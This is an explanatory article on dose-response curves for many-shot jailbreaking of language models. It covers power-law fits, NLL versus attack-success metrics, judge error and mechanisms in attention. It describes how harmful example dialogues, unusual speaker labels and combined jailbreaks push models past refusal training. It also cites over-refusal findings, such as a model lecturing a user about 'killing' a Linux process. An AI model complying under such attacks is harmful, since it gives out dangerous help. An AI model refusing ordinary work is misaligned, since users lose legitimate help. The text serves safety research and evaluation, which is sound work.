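# Dose-response curves for adversarial context and what their shapes say about safety training

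## Refusal, in-context learning and the idea of an adversarial dose

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to comply despite that training. In some jailbreaks, the user fills the prompt with text that makes compliance more likely, and success tends to rise with the amount of text. A dose-response curve for adversarial context plots a measure of compliance against the amount of this text.

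The best-known example is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 by placing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests ahead of the real request. The attack did not work at all with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

An evaluator who stopped at 5 examples would have reported that the model resists this attack, while one who tested only at 256 would have reported the opposite. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that many jailbreak papers still give results for only a few settings, even though success varies substantially with the number of examples, the number of conversation rounds and other choices. A single success rate is only one point on the curve, and the rest of the curve might help researchers tell whether safety training made some harmful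 answers unreachable or only raised the amount of context that an attacker needs.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model learns to refuse late in its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model to produce a "base model". In post-training, they refine it for use.

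A base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Nothing in pre-training singles out a dangerous request for special treatment, so a base model continues it like any other text.

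Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the standard early account of this sequence. The paper describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by human labellers, training a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and using those scores to train the first model further. This last stage also penalised the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) for drifting from the fine-tuned version. Post-training of this kind therefore changes a model while keeping it fairly close to what it was before, and the habit of continuing patterns in text plausibly survives.

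Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback can both teach a model to refuse. Fine-tuning, as Lambert explains, makes particular next tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning trains the model on judgements of whole responses, including examples of what to avoid.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Small changes in wording could change the result. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward. Each response to a safety-related prompt now receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward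 is their product, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. The model can answer directly, give only general information that stays within the policy, or decline and suggest an alternative. A dose-response curve therefore needs to distinguish not refusing from doing something harmful, since the two have become quite different outcomes.

Outsiders know much less about the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should act. Its summary of the training adds little else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the corresponding part of the next card. Researchers outside the laboratories therefore often have to infer what safety training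 did from how a model behaves, which is a large part of the appeal of measuring behaviour at many doses.

The inference is harder to make for products, because many run separate filters on prompts and responses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their safeguards. A test of the finished product therefore measures the combined effect of the model's refusals and the filters.

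### What examples in the prompt do

The context window is the amount of text a model can process as input, including the conversation so far. At the start of 2023 it held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research on Claude 2.0, reports that some models could take 1,000,000 tokens or more by April 2024. Attacks that need hundreds of examples became practical only as context windows grew.

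In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains several English sentences with their French translations and ends with an English sentence alone, a capable model will translate that sentence, even if no instruction mentions translation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) recounts that researchers first demonstrated this ability in GPT-3. Users rely on it to control a model's output more precisely.

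Many-shot jailbreaking places tens to hundreds of example exchanges, called shots, before the real request. In these shots, an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anil and colleagues found it effective on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so the weakness did not come from one company's training method.

Here safety training and in-context learning have opposite effects. Training has made the model likely to refuse a harmful request, but the prompt contains a long record of an assistant that never refuses, and a model that is good at extending patterns may extend this one. Anthropic reports that the model still refuses after a handful of shots but answers after a very large number.

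Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, improves with the number of examples along the same kind of curve as the attack. This suggests that the attack is at least partly ordinary in-context learning, though different mechanisms can produce the same kind of curve. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) finds that as harmful shots accumulate, the model's internal representation of the final request drifts away from the region associated with refusal. The paper compares this drift to fine-tuning that happens while the model reads, a comparison that relies on a mathematical approximation. It also proposes a defence that appends one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt, so context can also push the model towards refusal.

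If the connection is real, developers could weaken the attack by weakening in-context learning, but users would lose an ability they want. A more attractive option is to stop the model from learning harmful patterns while it still learns all the others, but Anil and colleagues expected this to be hard.

### Measuring compliance

The usual vertical axis is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, and the choice can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The mean ASR was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model graded the responses against a scoring guide.

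A second measure does without a judge. Researchers choose a particular harmful answer in advance and compute the probability that the model gives to it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −log P(harmful answer | shots, request)

Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many requests and many sets of shots. A lower NLL means that the attack works better. If added context raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the NLL falls from 13.8 to 6.9, using natural logarithms. An evaluator who samples 100 responses will very probably not see that answer either before or after the change. They used NLL because it can show an attack's progress while success is still too rare to count. An ASR of zero at 5 shots is therefore compatible with the shots having already made the answer more likely.

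NLL is also limited because it measures only how likely the model is to give one fixed answer. The model may comply using different wording, and the harmful answer may remain very unlikely even after a large drop in NLL.

Neither measure detects a model that is safe only because it over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests too. In Lambert's example from early chat models, a user asks how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process and receives a lecture on harming living beings. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between the rate of over-refusal and the rate of unsafe answers to toxic prompts. The table gives some of its results on the OR-Bench benchmark.

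| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and answered more than a tenth of the toxic ones unsafely. These are mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, and over-refusal has become less of a problem in frontier models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, although it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar pattern, with the weaker results mainly on requests about illegal substances. Single requests correspond to the far left of a dose-response curve, where there is no adversarial context.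 A curve that stays low as adversarial context increases would be a good result only if the model also kept answering harmless requests after the same long context.

### The pharmacological curve

In pharmacology, a dose-response curve relates the amount of a drug to the size of its effect. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* describes the typical shape. Below a threshold the drug is ineffective. Above it the effect rises with the dose, until it reaches a plateau where more of the drug adds little. The most common formula is the Hill equation:

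E = E_max · C^m / (EC50^m + C^m)

Here C is the concentration of the drug, E_max is the height of the plateau, EC50 is the half-effect dose (the concentration that produces half of E_max), and m sets the steepness. Going from 20% to 80% of the maximum effect takes sixteen times the concentration when m is 1, but only about a third more when m is 10. *Interactions of the protease inhibitor, ritonavir, with common anesthesia drugs* notes that a small change in concentration matters a great deal on the steep middle of such a curve and hardly at all on the flat top. You can't tell from a single measurement which of these regions it came from.

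The plateau may also lie below 100%, which makes "half-effect dose" ambiguous, as *On-target inhibition of Cryptosporidium parvum by nitazoxanide (NTZ) and paclitaxel (PTX)* points out. If a jailbreak levels off at 40% success, its relative half-effect dose is the one that gives 20%, but it has no absolute half-effect dose because no dose makes half of all requests succeed.

For a language model, the dose is the amount of adversarial context, which researchers count in shots, tokens, turns or attempts. The response can be either ASR or NLL. ASR measures how many requests succeed, much as a quantal curve in pharmacology shows what share of a population responds. NLL is closer to a graded curve, which shows how strong the effect is.

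Pharmacologists also use these curves to work out how a blocking drug acts. A blocker that competes reversibly with another drug for the same receptor shifts that drug's curve to the right without lowering the maximum, so a large enough dose of the drug overcomes it. Other blockers lower the maximum, and no dose of the drug restores it. Safety training could resemble either kind of blocker. If it only shifts the curve, a long enough context will defeat it, but if it lowers the maximum, some refusals will hold however much context the attacker adds.

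The comparison with a drug dose is imperfect because shots, unlike milligrams of a drug, are not interchangeable. Two prompts with the same number of shots can have very different effects, depending on what the shots contain. When Anil and colleagues targeted requests involving deception, shots drawn only from the topic of discrimination failed, while shots from a wide range of other topics worked about as well as shots on deception itself. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a similar dependence on content in newer models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Success rose with the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt and their strength, and harmless examples reduced it.

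*Jailbreaking?* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the order of examples and their relevance to the task strongly affect in-context learning. Anil and colleagues shuffled their shots at random, which keeps any one order from determining the result. The number of shots works as a dose only when researchers hold the kind and mix of examples constant and vary only their number.

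## How the choice of dose and success measure changes the curve

The shape of a dose-response curve depends on its axes as well as on the model. The same behaviour can look like a straight line, a sudden jump or a slow climb to a plateau, depending on how researchers count the dose, how they score the response and whether they use logarithmic axes.

### Counting the dose

Researchers usually measure dose in shots or tokens, and in most experiments the two rise together. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for malicious requests held 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens. If success depends on the number of examples, the model is probably learning from them, but if it depends on length, the model may just refuse less reliably after any long text. To separate these explanations, researchers have to hold either shots or tokens fixed. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim,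 Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 shots. The length of each shot still changed, from an average of about 1,000 tokens with 128 shots to 64 with 2,048.

When all shots are about equally long, the choice between counting shots and counting tokens matters less. If NLL follows a power law in the number of shots n, then NLL = C n^(-α). With L tokens per shot, the same law in terms of total tokens T is NLL = C L^α T^(-α). The exponent α stays the same, but the constant grows by a factor of L^α, which is 16 if L is 256 and α is 0.5. Researchers can therefore compare exponents across the two units, but not constants.

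The share of harmful examples is a separate dose from the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* proposes a model in which each harmful example adds evidence a in favour of complying and each harmless one removes evidence b. A prompt with n examples and a harmful share r shifts the balance towards compliance by n[ra − (1 − r)b]. At a fixed r, more examples therefore favour compliance if r is above b/(a + b) and refusal if it is below. Two researchers could plot success against the number of examples and find opposite trends only because they used different shares of harmful examples.

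Turns are harder to control as a dose, because an attacker in a conversation usually reacts to the replies. In the multi-turn attack of *ATTCK-R* (2026), a judge scores each turn and its feedback guides the attacker's next move. The attacker's tenth message therefore depends on the nine replies before it. If the attack stops at its first success, only the more resistant requests reach turn ten.

When the dose is the number of attempts, increasing it adds no context. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where the chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. The curve rises to a plateau even though each try is equally likely to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty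 can also change the curve's shape.

### From likelihood to probability

The choice between NLL and ASR for the vertical axis matters most at low doses. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, Anil and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% at 1, 2, 4 and 8 shots, although the NLL of harmful answers to such requests was already falling over that range. The ASR was 0.39% at 16 shots, 11.72% at 32 and 57.42% at 205.

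A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the harmful answer is a single token, such as "yes" to a question that tests for malicious attitudes, and its NLL is 8 n^(-0.5). The probability of the answer is e^(-NLL). The last two columns are for a 100-token answer in which each token's NLL follows the same formula.

| Shots | NLL, one token | Probability | NLL, 100 tokens | Probability |
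|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 800 | 4 × 10^(-348) |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 200 | 1 × 10^(-87) |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 100 | 4 × 10^(-44) |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 50 | 2 × 10^(-22) |

On log-log axes, the NLL of the one-token answer is a straight line. The answer's probability stays below 2% up to 4 shots and then rises quickly, which looks like a sudden onset, though the formula contains no threshold. The steepest point of the probability curve also depends on the horizontal axis. It is at 64 shots if the axis shows the logarithm of the number of shots, and at about 7 shots, where the probability is only 5%, if the axis is linear.

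The sampling temperature can sharpen the onset further. At temperature 0, which Kim and colleagues used, a model always outputs the most likely next token. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers in the example, the model always answers "no" until the probability of "yes" passes 50%, at about 133 shots, and always answers "yes" after that. The curve for that one question is a step from 0% to 100%. An ASR curve over many such questions rises gradually only because the questions reach their steps at different doses.

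The 100-token columns show the main weakness of NLL. The NLL of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so the long answer is still extremely unlikely at 256 shots even though each token has a probability of 61%. The slope on log-log axes is the same as before, but the constant is 100 times as large. An intercept can therefore look safer partly because the answers are longer.

The same thing happens with real data. Anil and colleagues also sum NLL over the tokens of an answer. For Claude 2.0, their values are below 10 on yes-or-no questions about personality but in the hundreds on malicious requests, where the answers are long. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(-174). Yet at 64 shots, their classifier judged 14% to 37% of the responses to malicious requests harmful, depending on the category. Those responses complied using different words from the answer that was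 scored, so converting an NLL to a probability gives something like a compliance rate only when there are very few ways to comply.

Averaging NLL over requests can mislead too. If one harmful answer has an NLL of 0.1 and another has 10, the average of 5.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, but the mean of the two probabilities is 45%.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* addresses the length problem by reporting the average NLL per token. It also uses judged responses at a few doses to estimate that jailbreaks on one of its datasets begin at an NLL of around 1.0 per token. It then extends the fitted line for a fine-tuned model and finds that the model would reach this value at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, roughly four times what fits in the model's context window. Calibrating NLL against judged behaviour is sensible, but this calibration holds for only one dataset and rests on very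 few judged points.

Kim and colleagues prefer ASR for two reasons. The first is that in their tests of Llama-3.1-8B, NLL fell steadily while ASR stayed close to zero over most of the range. We would expect this from the worked example, so it is a weak argument against NLL, except as a substitute for ASR. The second, stronger reason is that NLL tends to fall as context grows, whatever the text is about, so a falling line may show only that the model has become better at predicting text in this format. One could check this by measuring the likelihood of a refusal after the same context. If refusals become more likely just as quickly, the shots have not moved the model towards compliance.

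ASR measures what the model actually writes, but an ASR of zero still leaves some uncertainty. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a condition with no successes has a 95% upper bound of 3.6%. Some more recent models also have a low ASR at high doses. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports an ASR of 10.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots, after a rise from lower doses. A curve that ends there could be at the start of a much larger rise or close to its plateau.

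### How the judge bends the curve

A judge can count harmless responses as successes (false positives) and miss real ones (false negatives). If f is the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate, then

measured ASR = (1 − m) × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

*ATTCK-R* compared its judge, a language model, with human labels on 279 responses and found a false-positive rate (f) of 9.6% and a false-negative rate (m) of 14.8%. With these error rates, a curve that runs from 0% to 100% would appear to run from 9.6% to 85.2%. The plateau at 85% would wrongly suggest that some refusals persist however much context is added. In the one-token example, the true values of 0.03%, 14%, 37% and 61% would become about 10%, 20%, 37% and 55%. The measured values are nearly right in the middle of the range, but too high at the bottom and too low at the top, so the curve looks flatter than it is. For a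 model that rarely complies, a false-positive rate of this size could account for most of the measured ASR.

If f and m are the same at every dose, researchers can undo the distortion by solving the equation for the true ASR. But f and m may well change with the dose, because the model's responses change.

An experiment that Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026 shows how much the measured success rate can vary between judges at a high dose. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, and sampled 100 responses to each. A request counted as a success if any of its responses passed the judge. A keyword judge, which checks only that a response contains no listed refusal phrases, gave an ASR of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with a scoring guide gave 50%. Manual inspection, which was informal and subjective, gave about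 42%. Some of the responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request, which the keyword judge counted as successes because they had no refusal phrases.

With 100 samples per request, a single false positive from the judge is enough to count the request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries, even if the model never complied. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a judge probably repeats its mistakes on the same requests, which would slow the rise, but errors alone can still push the measured curve towards 100%. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which fits a power law to ASR over repeated attempts, notes that a classifier with fewer false positives could show the fit more accurately at large numbers of attempts.

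When the dose is context, a long prompt can make the model less coherent. Suppose that at a medium dose 40% of responses comply and 60% refuse, while at the highest dose 30% comply, 50% refuse and 20% are gibberish. A keyword judge, which counts every non-refusal as a success, would show success rising from 40% to 50%. A judge that requires a useful answer would show it falling from 40% to 30%. Readers could easily mistake that fall for a rise in refusals, although refusals also fell, from 60% to 50%. *Depth, Not Breadth* avoids this confusion by listing responses that are neither explicit refusals nor successes as a separate category.

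A judge with good overall accuracy may still misclassify responses at high doses. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the model had accepted or rejected each query. It was 96% accurate on 500 question-answer pairs from 12 datasets, but it may not be as accurate on garbled text written after 128,000 tokens of context. The classifier of Anil and colleagues was about 98% accurate on 2,000 hand-labelled responses. The measured rates of 0% at low doses confirm that it hardly ever mistook an ordinary refusal for compliance, but they aren't evidence of how it classified the stranger responses that may appear at high doses.

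*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. On a set of 330 responses without explicit refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it labelled successes were real successes according to the human labels. Since 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. The best of the six, JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, had a false-positive rate of 3.9% on this set and 5.8% on another that included refusals. These rates are low for single responses, but at 5.8%, 50 independent failed tries per request would produce at least one false success on about 95% of requests. The proportion of refusals, real successes and borderline responses changes along a dose-response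 curve, so researchers would need to check the judge against human labels at several doses, including the highest.

### Nested and fresh contexts

Researchers also have to decide how the prompts at different doses relate to each other. In a nested design, each prompt extends the one at the previous dose. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* uses this design, adding one shot to the context with N − 1 shots to make the context with N shots. In a fresh design, researchers draw a new random set of shots at every dose.

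Nesting makes comparisons between doses more precise. Some sets of shots happen to be more effective than others, but neighbouring doses in a nested design share most of this variation, so it largely cancels in the difference between their ASRs. Suppose the ASR at each of two doses has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The difference has a standard error of 14 points if the contexts are fresh and the errors are independent, but 4.5 points if nesting gives the errors a correlation of 0.9.

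If each larger dose extends the same context, an unusually effective shot near the start affects every later dose and can raise the whole curve. The points then lie close to a smooth line partly because they share text, so they don't independently confirm the curve's shape. A confidence interval that treats them as independent can be badly wrong. With a fresh context for each dose, these errors don't carry over, but the points scatter more, and a chance dip between two doses can look like a real fall in success.

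Anil and colleagues use overlapping prompts for both measures. For ASR, they crop a long run of shots from the start, so a larger dose adds text far from the final request and leaves the request and the nearest shots unchanged. For NLL, they run the model once over a prompt to get the likelihood of every answer in it. The first answer has no shots before it, the second has one, and so on. They average over many overlapping slices of a shuffled list, so they score largely the same answers at each dose. They acknowledge that both procedures add some bias to reduce variance, and that the estimates converge on the correct values as the amount of data grows.

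Using several independently shuffled sequences of shots, with each longer prompt extending the shorter ones in its sequence, would keep most of the precision and also show how much the curve depends on the particular shots. Kim and colleagues repeated every condition with five random orders of the examples and plotted the variation as error bars. Because they sampled at temperature 0, the bars reflect the order of the examples and not random choices by the model. The bars do not include the uncertainty from testing one particular set of requests.

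## The power law in many-shot jailbreaking

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer falls as a power law in the number of shots. Later work on many-shot jailbreaking usually starts from this result, although it comes from 2023 models.

The researchers used three sets of questions. For the misuse set, a model without harmlessness training wrote about 10,000 requests that break AI companies' usage policies. The researchers read 200 from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. The personality set contains yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The insult set contains 568 harmless questions, and the unwanted behaviour is to answer them with an insult. The researchers ran all three sets on Claude 2.0, and also ran the personality set on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They left out Google's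 models, which did not give users the probabilities needed to compute NLL.

On the personality set, about 128 shots were enough to make every model give the harmful answer almost every time. On the insult set, Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its responses after about 8 shots, and in more than 90% after 256. Misuse requests needed more shots, and the success rate varied by category.

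| Category | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Deception | 1.2% | 5.9% | 18.4% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Discrimination | 0.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.0% | 0.4% | 11.7% | 31.3% | 39.8% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in these rates, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Three of the categories clearly kept rising, by between 10 and 22 percentage points from 128 to 205 shots. Discrimination rose only 3 points, after rising 31 from 64 to 128. The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from 256 requests. The standard error near 65% would then be about 3 points, so the discrimination curve may or may not have begun to level off.

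### The formula and its constants

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted is

NLL = C n^(-α) + K

where n is the number of shots and NLL is the average over requests and sets of shots. In most of the experiments, the shots and the final request came from the same set of questions.

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the NLL approaches its floor, K. If K is zero, the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain. If K is 0.7, the answer's typical probability never rises much above 50%, however many shots the attacker adds.

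C is the height of the curve above the floor at one shot, and it sets the intercept. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no shots, but this is only approximate because the formula gives an infinite NLL when n is zero.

The slope α determines how quickly the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the height above the floor K by 2^(-α). If α is 0.5, a doubling removes 29% of the remaining height, and if α is 0.1, it removes only 7%. On log-log axes, the curve is a straight line when K is zero but flattens out at high doses when K is positive.

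The evidence for this formula is much stronger on some tests than on others. On the psychopathy questions, the plotted NLLs span several orders of magnitude, and the curves for all five models become straight after enough shots. On misuse requests, the NLLs stay between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 shots, a range so narrow that many formulas look alike. For example, a power law with no floor that falls from 560 to 400 has an α of about 0.08 and gives an NLL of 473 at 8 shots. A formula that subtracts the same amount at every doubling gives 480, less than 2% higher. The two formulas differ clearly only far outside the tested range, such as at 4,096 shots, where they would give about 286 and 240.

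Error bars might have helped to separate such alternatives, but the paper has none. Anil and colleagues argue that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on several datasets is worth more than measuring one dataset very precisely. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to show that the attack keeps improving with more shots. It is less convincing as support for a particular formula, especially if the formula will be used to predict how many shots an attack will need.

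Anil and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, which they call a bounded power law:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-α) + K

The new constant n_c marks roughly where the decline begins. When n is much smaller than n_c, the curve is nearly flat, and when n is much larger, it behaves like an ordinary power law. This version has a finite value at zero shots, and it fits the psychopathy results well even with few shots. The paper acknowledges that it might fit better simply because it has an extra parameter.

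### What changes the height and what changes the slope

Anil and colleagues compared five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models learned faster from the shots, so their curves had steeper slopes. A difference in slope matters more as the dose grows. Suppose two models have an NLL of 8 after one shot and neither has a floor. With a slope of 0.3, the NLL takes 1,024 shots to fall to 1, but with a slope of 0.5 it takes only 64. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be even more vulnerable to the attack.

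On two harmless tasks, however, TruthfulQA (a test of truthful answers) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), a formula with the same slope for every model fitted well, and size changed only the floor. These results come from an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Larger models therefore do not have steeper slopes in all in-context learning, and they may not have them for every harmful behaviour either.

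Changing the format of the shots changed the intercept substantially but hardly changed the slope, nearly the opposite of the effect of changing size. In the standard attack, the shots look like a dialogue with a label before each speaker's words. A developer might try to block the attack by detecting those labels, so Anil and colleagues tested three alternative sets on the insult questions. The unusual labels seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered them.

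They also examined the model's activations to see how it handled unfamiliar labels. They found a direction that separates the real user label from the real assistant label, then replaced both labels with unrelated words and measured how well the activations at those words matched this direction. The match improved over the first few exchanges, so the model seems to infer from context which speaker is which. This may explain why the slope stayed about the same.

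The topic of the shots mattered more than their formatting. When the final request was about deception, varied shots from other categories still worked, but shots about discrimination alone did not. The researchers also tried varied shots on requests from the other categories, each time excluding the request's own category. The attack was weaker in most categories, but it still improved steadily with more shots. An attacker may therefore not need examples of the exact information they want, which matters most for dangerous knowledge they don't already have.

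Varied shots may transfer, when narrow ones do not, because a varied set lets the model infer a general rule, such as "this assistant answers harmful requests", while a narrow set supports only a rule about one topic. An even more general rule, that the assistant answers everything, fits newer evidence less well. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful shots with shots in which an assistant answers harmless requests. If the model learned only that the assistant always complies, both kinds of shot would help the attack. But on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, each doubling of the number of harmless shots lowered the odds of compliance by 12% to 13%. Harmless shots made no clear difference on OLMo-3.1-32B and raised compliance very slightly on GPT-OSS-20B.

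Attackers can combine the shots with other jailbreaks. When Anil and colleagues added a simple one that pits the model's helpfulness against its safety training, the attack succeeded more often at every dose. An automatically optimised string of text helped a lot when there were no shots but much less in long prompts. The number of shots an attack needs therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, and a curve for plain shots may underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

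### The same kind of curve on harmless tasks

The most important comparison in the paper is with harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues gave a model growing numbers of solved examples from six question-answering datasets and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer to a new question. The NLL also followed a power law in the number of examples.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" takes this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning work through related mechanisms. If models get better at predicting nearly any kind of answer after seeing more examples of it, harmful answers should become more likely too, unless safety training specifically prevents this. The paper's experiments suggest that safety training did not prevent it, since training mainly raised the intercept and left the slope unchanged.

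The comparison has an important weakness, however, because the researchers ran the harmless tasks on the base model for Claude 2.0 and the harmful ones on safety-trained models. A better test would measure both kinds of task on the same model. If the two kinds share a mechanism, anything that steepens or flattens one curve should usually do the same to the other. The results on model size are mixed by this standard. Size changed the slope on harmful behaviours but not on TruthfulQA or GSM8K, though these measurements come from different model families.

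A more basic problem is that very different processes can produce power laws, so a straight line on log-log axes does not identify the process behind it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fits the power law −log(ASR) = a N^(-b) to the attack success rate (ASR) over N repeated attempts, although the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* traces such curves to averaging over requests of unequal difficulty.

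A line can also look straight over the tested range without being a true power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the exponent for repeated attempts drifts as the number of attempts grows. With a finite set of requests, the curve eventually departs from the fitted law because only the most resistant request is left. A similar drift could go unnoticed in many-shot curves, particularly where the NLL changes by less than a third over the whole range. A Bayesian account that treats each shot as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking can also produce curves that are hard to tell from power laws over a limited range of doses.

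Researchers could get stronger evidence for a shared mechanism by switching off the parts of a model that carry out ordinary in-context learning and checking whether the jailbreak curve flattens as well. Anil and colleagues did not do this, but they did work out how such parts might produce a power law.

### How attention could produce a power law

They start with the induction head, a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. It does this through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to gather information from earlier tokens. Each attention head, one unit of this mechanism, assigns every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the information at those tokens.

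The toy model in the paper's appendix extends this idea to prompts with many examples. If a prompt lists objects with their colours and ends with the word "sky", for example, the model processes it in three stages.

1. The early layers condense each shot i into a list of numbers, v_i. Part of v_i represents the common task, which is to name the colour. The rest is specific to the shot, such as a tendency to say "yellow" after an example about bananas.
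2. A single attention head gives equal attention to all n shots, so it passes on their average, h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n.
3. The remaining layers combine h_n with the final question, x, and produce the desired answer with probability f(x + h_n). In a jailbreak, the desired answer is the harmful one.

As the number of shots grows, the parts specific to each shot cancel out. The average h_n approaches v, the average over all possible shots, and the probability of success approaches f(x + v). The power law describes how quickly this happens.

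To find the speed, treat v_i as a single number with variance σ². When h_n is close to v, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + h_n) ≈ f(x + v) + f′ · (h_n − v) + ½ f″ · (h_n − v)²

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of f at x + v. Now average over many random sets of shots. The error h_n − v is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its mean is zero, so the middle term disappears. The squared error is always positive, and its mean is σ²/n. This leaves

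average success ≈ f(x + v) + f″σ²/(2n)

The gap between the current success rate and its limit is therefore proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the gap is 10 percentage points at 4 shots, it is 5 points at 8 shots and 1 point at 40. If the limiting probability is above zero, the NLL approaches its limit at the same rate. In the fitted formula, α is 1 and the floor K is −log f(x + v).

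In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, Anil and colleagues stopped at the middle term of the expansion. They obtained a different exponent for varied shots, 1/2, because the error h_n − v for a single prompt is typically proportional to 1/√n. The measured curves average over many prompts, which cancels the middle term, so the later derivation suits them better.

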